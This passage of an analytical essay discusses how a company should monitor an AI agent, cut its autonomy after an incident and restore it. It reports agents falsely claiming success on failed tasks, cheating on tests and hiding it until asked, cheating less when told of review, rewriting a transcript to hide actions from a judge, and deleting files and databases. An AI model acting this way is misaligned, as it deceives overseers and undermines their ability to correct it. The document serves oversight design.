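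CUSUM charts can be slow to detect small changes. In another of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%. After 200 patients, the score was over the limit in only 32% of runs.

The mix of tasks matters too. Steiner and colleagues studied records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, but the trainees handled relatively simple cases, and a senior surgeon took over if serious difficulties arose. On a chart that didn't adjust for these differences, the trainees looked much better than their colleagues.

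Steiner and colleagues solved the problem by making each score depend on the patient's risk. On a chart for detecting a doubling of the odds of death, a low-risk patient's death added 0.67 and a high-risk patient's only 0.26. The billing company could give a failed address correction a larger score than a failed merger of two customer databases. But someone has to judge each task's risk beforehand. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who help rate their own patients' risk can, knowingly or not, make themselves look better than they are. For the same reason, neither the agent nor the team that depends on it should rate the difficulty of its tasks.

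An alarm cannot identify the cause of the failures. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the deaths that triggered it, because the cause may be another member of the team or risks missing from the model. A billing agent's failures might come from a faulty database connection.

### Failures that nobody notices

A chart can count only the failures that somebody notices, and AI agents can be poor at reporting their own. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success on 64 of those. It never reported a failure, although it had a command for doing so. *CURA* found no evidence of strategic deception.

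If the billing company relied on reports like these, it would learn of about one failure in ten. An agent that failed once in 100 changes would then appear to fail once in 1,000, which is the acceptable rate. With a threshold of 4, the alarm would come after about 13,800 changes on average, and the agent would have failed about 138 times by then. If the company noticed half the failures, the alarm would come after about 710 changes and seven failures.

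The company therefore needs a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people also review a sample of the cases that automated monitors did not flag, to estimate how many failures the monitors miss. If risky tasks make up a larger share of the sample than of the agent's normal work, the company has to weight the results to correct for the difference.

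The cost depends on how low a failure rate the company wants to establish. If reviewers check 299 randomly chosen changes and find no hidden failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 changes contain one. At $5 per review, this costs about $1,500. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, reviewers must check 2,995 changes and again find no failures, which costs about $15,000. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see.

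### Warning signs

Near misses, blocked actions and attempts to exceed permissions are usually more common than serious failures, so responding to them often lets a company act earlier. But they are weaker evidence of a problem, because agents that are working well produce them too.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the agent's written reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Such a phrase therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, compared with 10 for a failure on the billing company's chart. A company that stopped the agent at the first such phrase would interrupt nearly half of the successful runs.

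Kumar and colleagues combined several weak signals, including the length of the agent's output and how much the screen was changing, in a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) score. They set the threshold to give a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs. The monitor caught 42% of the failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended. When a stronger model took over the planning after an alarm, the number of tasks fully solved rose from 290 to 305. The monitor was poor at detecting failures that happened quickly and with few signs of trouble.

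*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also applies CUSUM to an agent's behaviour. Its monitors can learn what is normal from healthy runs alone, so a company could set one up before its agent had ever failed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When auto mode was new, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic staff. At that rate, a harmless session would last only about 250 actions on average if every block ended the agent's autonomy, and about 5,000 with a limit of twenty. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, although an agent that keeps trying similar actions could get several for the same reason. A false block usually leads only to a retry, because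 the agent can look for another way to do the task.

The same classifier missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. If misses are independent, an agent that tried three such actions in a row would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't count toward the trigger, so it works best against an agent that is blocked repeatedly.

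One attempt may be enough to trigger tighter review when the warning sign is more serious. The classifier that Anthropic built for its test environments acts the first time a model tries to escape. The same rule would be impractical for ordinary blocked actions because they are too frequent. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

Near misses are harder to count because someone often has to report them, and penalties can discourage reporting. The company could log blocked actions automatically and use employees' reports mainly to investigate causes.

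### Sudden and gradual decline

A company may also want to adjust an agent's autonomy continuously as measurements of the agent's condition change. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated such a rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. TRAP combines estimates of the agent's trustworthiness, its stability and the risk of its situation into a readiness score, which determines how much authority the agent should have, from 0 to 5.

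TRAP is designed to lower an agent's authority faster than it raises it. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 from one observation to the next, authority falls immediately to the level the new score supports. To gain one level, the agent needs three observations in a row clearly above the range for its current level. Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that requires three qualifying observations in either direction.

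Shihab and colleagues generated 100 artificial histories, each lasting 100 intervals. Readiness declined at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. When the decline was abrupt, TRAP restricted authority immediately, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. They then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. For each rule, the table shows the number of intervals, out of the 20 before recovery began, when authority was higher than readiness supported.

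| How quickly readiness declined | TRAP | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| In one interval | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

TRAP did well in the abrupt case and badly in all the others. It lowers authority only when readiness falls quickly, so readiness can fall to any level without triggering a restriction if each step is small enough. When the decline took 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP did not restrict authority in any of the 100 histories. The figure is lower for the slowest decline only because readiness took longer to fall below the level the agent already held.

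The histories are synthetic. A random number generator produced them, no AI agent took part, and the six levels of authority carry no actual permissions. Shihab and colleagues also judged whether authority was too high by the same readiness score that TRAP uses, so the simulation cannot show whether either rule would prevent harm. The weakness under gradual decline follows from the rule itself, though, so it doesn't depend on the details of the data.

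A billing agent could get worse overnight after a model update, or gradually as changes in the company's customers bring it more cases that it handles badly. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to how low readiness is, but they have not tested it. A CUSUM chart might also serve as the second trigger, because it adds up many small signs of decline.

### False alarms and permanent revocation

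Any trigger that can detect a bad agent will sometimes go off for a good one. If a good agent sets off a false alarm once in 1,000 tasks and the company permanently revokes its autonomy in response, the agent will keep its autonomy for 1,000 tasks on average. Out of 100 such agents, about 37 will still have their autonomy after 1,000 tasks, and probably none or one after 5,000.

A better trigger only delays the false alarm. With a threshold of 4, a system that fails at the acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 would run for about 13,800 tasks before setting one off. Using several triggers together makes false alarms more frequent. Three independent triggers that each give a false alarm once in 3,000 tasks will together give about one every 1,000 tasks.

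Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can cooperate, which lowers their own payoff but raises the other player's by more, or defect, which changes neither. In versions with noise, players sometimes defect by accident. A strategy called Grim cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects in every later round, much like a company that permanently revokes autonomy after one alarm.

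*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calculates how 26 simple strategies perform against one another when players take turns. It compares Grim with Forgiver, which defects once after the other player defects and then tries to cooperate again. With a 5% error rate and a benefit three times the cost, two Forgivers earned an average of 174.8 points each over 100 rounds, compared with 200 for perfect cooperation. Two Grim players earned only 28.1 each, because an early accident usually ended their cooperation.

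Forgiver lost 36.1 points against a player who always defects, while Grim gained 9.5. Forgiver's success also depended on how valuable cooperation was. When Zagorsky and colleagues simulated the strategies competing over time, a group led by Forgiver won from 77% of starting points if cooperating gave the other player three times what the cooperator gave up. If it gave only twice as much, the group that included Forgiver won from 33%, and Grim alone won from 52%.

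People seem to adjust to noise in a similar way. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the game for money. In the noisy games where cooperation could pay, people still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, versus 13–42% in similar games without noise. The successful strategies in the noisy games did not retaliate after the first defection, and many later went back to cooperating. FORRT's replication database records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

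A company could also tolerate a fixed number of alarms before revoking autonomy permanently. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) analyses similar strategies, in which two players cooperate only if both their records are below a cutoff. These strategies can sustain cooperation despite occasional errors if the gain from cheating is small enough. But if alarms never expire and the cutoff is five, a sound system with one false alarm in 1,000 tasks loses its autonomy after 5,000 tasks on average. On a CUSUM chart, by contrast, later successes gradually cancel a failure.

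The comparison with games has limits. Players retaliate partly to discourage further defections, but an AI agent may not respond to the threat of revocation. Every defection in these games also does about the same harm, while destroying a database does thousands of times as much harm as mistyping an address. Being lenient about a first failure is therefore much riskier if the failure is severe.

The company can also let the agent keep working and check each change before it takes effect, whereas a player using Forgiver has to risk another defection to find out whether the other player will cooperate. Suppose the company reviews 100 changes after every alarm and stops reviewing if it finds nothing wrong. A sound agent with one false alarm in 1,000 unreviewed changes would have about 9% of its changes reviewed. Averaged over all its changes, review would cost 45 cents per change, compared with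 $5 if review were permanent.

Investigating an alarm helps as well. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that people cooperate more in noisy games when they can see what their partner intended to do. A company can rarely tell what an agent intended, but it can often find out whether an alarm was false. If it was, the company has no reason to count it against the agent.

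## How far should autonomy be cut, and for which tasks and systems?

When an alarm turns out to be real, the company must decide how much of the agent's work to review. Reviewing all of it may cost more than the failures it prevents. The company must also decide whether to restrict other agents, which may have the same fault.

### When a review is worth its cost

A company that wants to minimise its average losses should review an action when the probability of failure times its cost is greater than the cost of the review. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites Horvitz's similar 1999 argument that software should weigh the expected losses from acting against those from deferring to its user.

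After the billing agent's 1,000 successes, the chance that its next change fails is about 1 in 9,950. A failure costs $40,000, so the expected loss is $4.02 per change, and a $5 review isn't worth buying. After the agent destroys the customer records, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 6,800 and the expected loss rises to $5.88, so the company should review the next change.

With this record, the incident changes the decision about review only if a failure costs between about $34,000 and $49,800. If a failure cost $20,000, for example, the incident would raise the expected loss from $2.01 to only $2.94, which would not justify review.

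| Cost of one failure | Expected loss per change before the incident | Expected loss after the incident | Expected loss if the agent is certainly unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $1 |
| $20,000 | $2.01 | $2.94 | $200 |
| $40,000 | $4.02 | $5.88 | $400 |
| $400,000 | $40.19 | $58.80 | $4,000 |

The agent's record matters to the decision to review only when a failure costs between $500 and $50,000. Below that range, review isn't worthwhile even for an agent that is certainly unsound, and above it, review is worthwhile even for one that is certainly sound.

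These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every failure. If the expected loss is $5.88 per change, a $5 review pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than 85% of failures. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that catch rate would save the company about 80 cents per change, before subtracting the $5 cost of the review.

The calculations also assume that the company noticed every earlier failure, and doubts about that can matter much more than the incident itself. If the company noticed only half, the expected loss per change would be roughly $170 after the incident. It would already have been $6.75 before the incident, so the company should have been reviewing changes all along.

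Expected cost may be too lenient a standard for irreversible harm. It treats one loss of $40,000 as equal to a hundred losses of $400, but a company can correct a hundred invoices and may not survive losing its only copy of its customer records. A stricter rule would limit the chance of any such loss. If the company accepted at most a 1% chance of another failure, it could let the agent make only about 75 more changes without review. Even if the company were certain the agent was sound, it could allow only about 100. A limit this strict is practical only for a few dangerous actions, which the company would review every time. It could also make some of those actions reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions.

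### The failed task and tasks like it

Suppose that only 50 of the agent's 1,000 successes were deletions, and that skill at deletions is unrelated to skill at anything else. The agent's record on deletions would then be 50 successes and one failure. The odds that it is sound at deletions would be about 0.016 to 1, and the expected loss about $390 per deletion. Even if a failure cost only $20,000, the expected loss would be nearly $200, so the company clearly should review deletions.

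Reviewing only deletions would cost about 25 cents per change, averaged over all the agent's work. The agent's 950 other changes all succeeded, so changes of that kind can continue without review. California made a similar distinction when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

An agent uses the same skills for different tasks, so the company also has to consider tasks similar to the one that failed. The probable cause of the failure is the best guide to which of them are risky. If the agent misread a customer number, it could make the same mistake when merging two accounts. If it used a deletion command it did not understand, merges may be safe, but other uses of that command are not. Until the company knows the cause, it could review every change that is hard to undo.

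People can misjudge which tasks are similar. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that the same problems are difficult for AI and humans, and so concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. If the billing agent fails at something a trainee could do, its manager may lose confidence in its harder work too, although the failure may be weak evidence about that work.

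### Do people adjust their trust task by task?

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
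| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email caused particular concern, although the assignment had higher stakes. The students could check the agent's choice of file before submitting the assignment, but the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, which all 20 students raised as a concern. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect.

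The study is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. The researchers did not deliberately make the agent fail, so their findings concern where people want review rather than how they respond to an incident.

Other evidence suggests that people's beliefs about an AI system carry over between tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher someone estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

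Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible, because people may carry over their view of an agent's competence from one task to another while wanting different amounts of control over each. Similarly, under the cost rule, a failure at one task can raise the estimated probability of failure at another, but the cost of failure depends on the task.

### When distrust spreads to other systems

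Other experiments tested whether people who see one automated device fail also lose trust in the devices around it. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single estimate for both.

With only two aids, the unreliable one made up half the system, but later experiments with four and eight gauges gave similar results (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016, *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*). With eight gauges, one aid that was right 70% of the time affected how people treated the other seven.

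Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Compared with those who imagined an uneventful flight, this group had less trust in the masks and in unrelated devices such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second experiment, in which some of 120 people imagined a rental car with a false low-fuel warning, gave similar results. The main statistical tests combine the failed device with the others, so they don't show how much of the effect came from reduced trust in the other devices. Some loss of trust in those devices may also be reasonable, since a faulty mask system could be a sign of poor maintenance.

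However, distrust of one part of a system does not always spread to the other parts. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gave 82 students a simulated smart home with automated lighting in four rooms. After 12 trials without errors, the living-room lighting became 60% reliable. When each room had its own voice assistant, trust in the living-room lighting fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, while trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. When one assistant controlled every room, trust in the living-room lighting fell by a similar amount, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to 65.

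The number of voices did not affect how people used the system. Both groups relied less on the living-room lighting. Lopez and colleagues also point out that most of these experiments are short, and that in the few lasting several days, people judged each component separately. The manager of a billing agent may therefore get better over time at telling the agent's strengths from its weaknesses.

Distrust can also spread between organisations. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 studies with 3,724 people. In a typical study, participants read that an algorithm or a person working for one US state had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another algorithm or person, working for a different state, was to make mistakes. In one study with 502 people, the average rating was 5.44 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person.

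The difference arose because participants thought that algorithms resembled one another more than people do. When the researchers told them that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the ratings were nearly the same, 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person. In another study, the rating for a second algorithm was 5.39 if it would make the final decision but 4.30 if it would only assist a person. Having a person make the decision may reassure people too much, since human reviewers can miss many mistakes.

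Some language models in Chen's experiment also rechecked teammates that had never been wrong. Whether this caution is excessive depends on how much the systems have in common.

### Copies and other models

If the billing company runs ten copies of its agent with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, the copies are in effect one agent. The company should therefore count one copy's failure as evidence about all ten, along with the successes of all ten. If each copy has completed 1,000 changes and one then fails, the shared record is 10,000 successes and one failure, which is about what a sound agent would produce. The expected loss is about $4.00 per change, so the cost rule does not require review.

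Copies can also fail at the same time. If a supplier changes a file's format, all ten copies might misread it before anyone notices the first failure. The company therefore has good reason to pause similar actions by every copy while it looks for the cause, even if their shared record is excellent.

Copies of a model may differ in their tools, instructions and permissions. A copy that can only read the database cannot destroy it, even if it shares the billing agent's faults. Clearer instructions can also make a large difference. When Anthropic reran its cybersecurity incidents, a direct note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from engaging with a real company's system. The billing company could test each configuration by replaying the incident on a copy of the database.

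Sometimes the systems that need restricting are those that share an access token, rather than those that share a model. Any agent or program with PocketOS's overly broad access token could have deleted its database, so the company needed to restrict the token wherever it was in use.

Different models share some faults too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another. These rates were at least about double the researchers' baselines. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing a failed model with another strong one may therefore help less than a company expects, especially if both come from the same developer.

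Models from different developers also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. Their shared mistakes were often confident, but the sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

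These studies concern answers to questions, so the billing company can't use them to estimate how likely another model is to destroy its records. But they are a reason to test other models on the situation that caused the failure. Suspending them all would be hard to justify without further evidence, such as a replay in which they make the same mistake.

### Which component failed?

A company may divide an agent's work among components, so that one proposes a change, another evaluates it and a third carries it out. After an incident, investigators should compare the proposal, the approval and the command that ran. If the command differs from what the evaluator approved, the component that carried it out is probably at fault. If the command matches the approval and the proposal was harmful, both the proposer and the evaluator failed.

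The 1,000 successes are much weaker evidence about the evaluator than about the proposer. If all of those proposals were good, an evaluator that approved everything would have done just as well, and the proposal that destroyed the records may have been the first harmful one the evaluator had to catch.

Suppose a good evaluator misses 11% of harmful changes, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's test, and a poor one misses 86%, as the human testers did. One miss then divides the odds that the evaluator is good by about 8. If the odds were even before the miss, the evaluator is now probably poor. The proposer's failure is stronger evidence, since it divides the odds that the proposer is good by 100, but the proposer also has 1,000 relevant successes in its favor.

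The evaluator should therefore lose the authority to approve similar changes on its own until the company has tested it on harmful proposals. It can keep the authority to block such changes, because an evaluator that misses some failures may still catch others.

The company should also check whether the proposer and evaluator use the same model. If their mistakes were independent, an unsound proposer that fails once in 100 changes would have a harmful change approved by a good evaluator about once in 900. If the evaluator misses the same mistakes the proposer makes, the rate could be close to one in 100. Shajari notes that a company may need evidence that an evaluator is reliable before relying on its assessments, and that an evaluator should not be given authority just because it is more sophisticated.

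### Tying authority to current evidence

Shajari's proposal for continuous authorisation would make these cuts automatic. A person or organisation sets a limit on what an agent may ever do. Within that limit, the agent's authority depends on which claims about it, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision", are supported by evidence that still applies. A written policy determines how much authority each claim justifies.

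The failure could undermine the claim that the billing agent handles deletions safely. The policy might then require review of deletions and leave the rules for address corrections unchanged. Two companies could reach different decisions from the same evidence because one accepts more risk.

Shajari tested a prototype in simulated trading. The agent's ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the policy initially limited live orders to $10,000. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the agent's evaluation, the system cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, so the agent could only propose simulated trades. It restored the agent's earlier authority when conditions returned to normal. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live after the same kind of change, with a $5,000 limit.

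In other tests, replacing the agent's model reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. After a cut in authority, the system also rejected an order it had already approved but not yet sent to the simulated broker.

These tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent harm. People had to specify in advance which evidence depended on which conditions, and the system would not respond to a dependency they had missed. Shajari did not test reducing autonomy in response to the agent's own behaviour, which is the case that matters most after an incident. The tests also did not cover an agent that delegates work to other agents, or any use outside trading.

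The prototype also separates tasks less finely than the billing company would want. It gives all of an agent's authority a single version number, so a new limit on deletions would cancel approvals for address corrections already in the queue. The company would have to approve those corrections again, even though they had not changed. Shajari suggests adding separate version numbers for different tasks or resources, but has not built them.

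## What should be required before autonomy is restored?

In Shajari's simulation, the trading agent regained its earlier authority as soon as market conditions returned to normal. That makes sense when something outside an agent caused the loss of authority. After an agent's own failure, the company needs evidence that the agent is reliable enough to work without review. The agent's manager may be willing to trust it again long before that evidence exists, or may still be unwilling long after.

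### Winning back trust

Researchers have tested ways for a robot to win back people's trust, such as apologising, explaining the failure, denying responsibility or promising to do better. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's meta-analysis of 22 of these studies, with 3,763 participants, compared such strategies with making no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood said the overall effect, though statistically significant, was too small to matter in practice (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

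Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of the four strategies had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. This may be partly because the mistakes came so close together that trust did not have time to recover between them, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out.

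*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) describes an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. Trust fell significantly more when the robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. A developer that announces a fix before testing it risks a similar loss of trust.

Announcing a fix can also restore too much trust. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI's labels for pictures of shapes or animals, half of them unfamiliar. The AI was right 80% of the time, then 20%, then 80% again. Before the last phase, some participants read an apology, a denial, a promise or a notice that the AI's model had been updated, and the rest read nothing.

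Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad phase. At the end, people who had read the update notice trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing. They also trusted it more than participants had at the start. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the notice alone produced the difference. If the billing company waited only for its manager's trust to return, a well-worded announcement could lead it to restore the agent's autonomy early.

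### Should an apology count?

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Such an apology is evidence that an agent will behave better only if agents that will improve apologise more often than agents that won't.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models' apologies predict what they do next in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate.

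After a round in which both copies had defected, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 79% of the time if it had apologised and 51% if it had not. Mistral Large 3 was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (49%) than if it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time and then almost always cooperated, so their apologies could not help predict which copies would defect. In another condition, all 30 pairs of Mistral copies apologised to each other and then defected.

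The models had not really played the earlier round, and cooperating in a game is very different from handling a database correctly. Still, the results suggest that a company would have to measure what an apology predicts for each model, and perhaps for each new version. A simpler restoration rule would give apologies no weight, however persuasive they are. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly prefer apologies that include an explanation, and a developer could train an agent to write those without changing how it handles deletions.

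The facts in an apology can be useful, though. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks with tests they could pass only by cheating. When asked for a final report, the agents admitted the cheating in all 55 cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had cheated 52 times between them and had never mentioned it before being asked.

The billing company should therefore ask its agent what happened. An accurate answer is some evidence that the agent reports honestly, but not that the company can now let it make deletions without supervision.

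### Finding the cause and testing the repair

The billing company can use a diagnosis to decide what to repair and which other tasks to worry about. But a diagnosis can be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its July incidents partly was. The company can test a diagnosis by running the agent on a copy of the database, with and without the suspected cause. If the agent destroys the records only when the cause is present, the diagnosis is probably right.

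The same replay can test the repair. Suppose the unrepaired agent destroys the records in 20% of replays. If the repair had no effect, there would be only about a 1% chance of 20 clean replays in a row. Replaying the incident is much faster than waiting for a rare failure to happen again in normal work. But it tests for only one kind of failure, so the company also has to check that the repair hasn't damaged the agent's other skills.

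After a repair, a system's earlier record counts in full if an assessor is certain the new version is no worse, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), but a little doubt can make that record much less useful. In one example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car's new operating conditions are no worse than its old ones. A thousand clean scenarios under the old conditions then replace only about 120 under the new ones.

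If the repair is a simple program that blocks deletions, it might have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao show that passing more tests never ends up lowering a cautious assessor's confidence in such a system, although it can lower confidence in other systems.

An independent assessor can question a diagnosis that suits the people who made it, but also needs evidence that the agent could not have altered. In Ghosh's main tests, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to a protected record caught only 27. In a separate scripted demonstration, a single rewrite of the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple stand-in for the judge, although the protected record still contained them. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the protected record.

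An outside assessment is probably worth its cost after destroyed customer records, but not after a mistyped address.

### Clean changes under review

Tighter review gives the company better evidence than unreviewed work does. A reviewer checks each proposal before it can do harm, so the company can learn from a bad proposal at a cost of $5 instead of $40,000. Review can also reveal mistakes that nobody would have noticed after they took effect.

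However, an agent may behave better when told that someone will check its work. On 60 of Ghosh's impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times under the ordinary instructions. It cheated 8 times when the instructions included a sentence about an AI reviewer reading the transcript, and 6 times when the sentence mentioned a human reviewer. If being watched reduced the billing agent's failures as much, its failure rate could roughly triple when review ended. Being watched may have no effect on honest mistakes, such as misreading a field.

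Telling Sonnet not to write special cases for the tests worked better than any warning about review, and cut the cheating to one task. A company can keep such an instruction after it ends review. It can also keep recording the agent's work, tell the agent so, and check a random sample of changes afterwards. In a follow-up, Ghosh gave Sonnet a command line that he falsely described as unrecorded, and none of its four remaining cheats used it. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to be conclusive.

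### From 64 changes to 15,000

If its reviewers catch every failure, the billing company should ask for enough clean changes to raise the odds that the agent is sound above 395 to 1. Beyond that point, the company gains on average by ending review, which costs $5 per change. Unreviewed failures cost an average of $400 per change if the agent is unsound and $4 if it is sound, so ending review loses $395 per change in the first case and saves $1 in the second.

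An agent that starts at even odds reaches the required odds of about 395 to 1 after about 601 clean changes, because 1.01^601 is about 395. One failure cancels about 463 successes, so the billing agent now needs 1,064 in total and already has 1,000. It could return to unreviewed work after 64 more, which would cost $320 to review. After a full reset, it would need another 601, which would cost about $3,000 to review.

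The 64 changes are a weak test by themselves, because an unsound agent would complete them without a failure about 53% of the time. Nearly all of the company's confidence comes from the 1,000 earlier successes and the assumption that every agent is one of two types. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the same costs.

| Assumption | Further clean changes if the whole record counts | Clean changes after a full reset |
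|---|---|---|
| Unsound agents fail once in 100 changes | 64 | 601 |
| The same, but the company noticed only half of earlier failures | 565 | 601 |
| Unsound agents fail once in 1,000 changes | About 5,500 | About 3,950 |
| Every failure rate is equally likely at first | About 15,000 | About 8,000 |

If unsound agents fail only once in 1,000 changes, the agent's successes are much weaker evidence of which type it is, and they no longer outweigh the failure. The last row uses the same prior as Littlewood and Wright's reactor tests, and there too a reset is more lenient than counting the agent's full record.

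The repair also affects how many clean changes the agent needs. If the company discounted the agent's old record as steeply as in the self-driving example, the 1,000 successes would count as about 120, and the agent would need about 944 further clean changes in the two-type calculation instead of 64.

The kind of task also matters. If only 50 of the 1,000 successes were deletions, and skill at other work doesn't carry over, the agent needs about 1,014 clean deletions before it can delete records unreviewed. If one change in 20 is a deletion, that would take about 20,000 changes. The company might reasonably decide to keep reviewing deletions indefinitely, since they are rare enough that reviewing them takes little work.

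### Returning autonomy in steps

The company can restore some autonomy before it is sure about the rest, so it doesn't have to choose between 64 and 15,000. Aircraft regulators face a similar problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that there might be about 1,000 test flights before certification, while Airbus's A320 series had already flown more than 62 million times. No test programme could support a claim about that many flights. But a regulator can ask for enough confidence about the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

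Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this, called confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars. The developer expands its service in stages, and each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will operate without a failure over a limited period ahead.

The billing company could set its stages by how much a single failure can cost. For example, it could limit the agent to a few records at a time or to records with a recent backup. The table shows the largest loss for which skipping a $5 review is still worthwhile. It uses the most demanding assumption above, that every failure rate was equally likely at first.

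| Clean changes since the failure | Chance that the next change fails | Largest possible loss without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 500 | $2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 8,000 | $40,000 |

Even on this assumption, the agent could immediately resume tasks where a failure would cost less than $2,500, provided its earlier successes still count. It would have to wait much longer before making changes that could destroy every customer record.

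Successes should count towards the next stage only if the tasks are similar to those the agent would do there and someone has checked the results. For example, reviewers should see the agent merge some accounts before it merges them without review.

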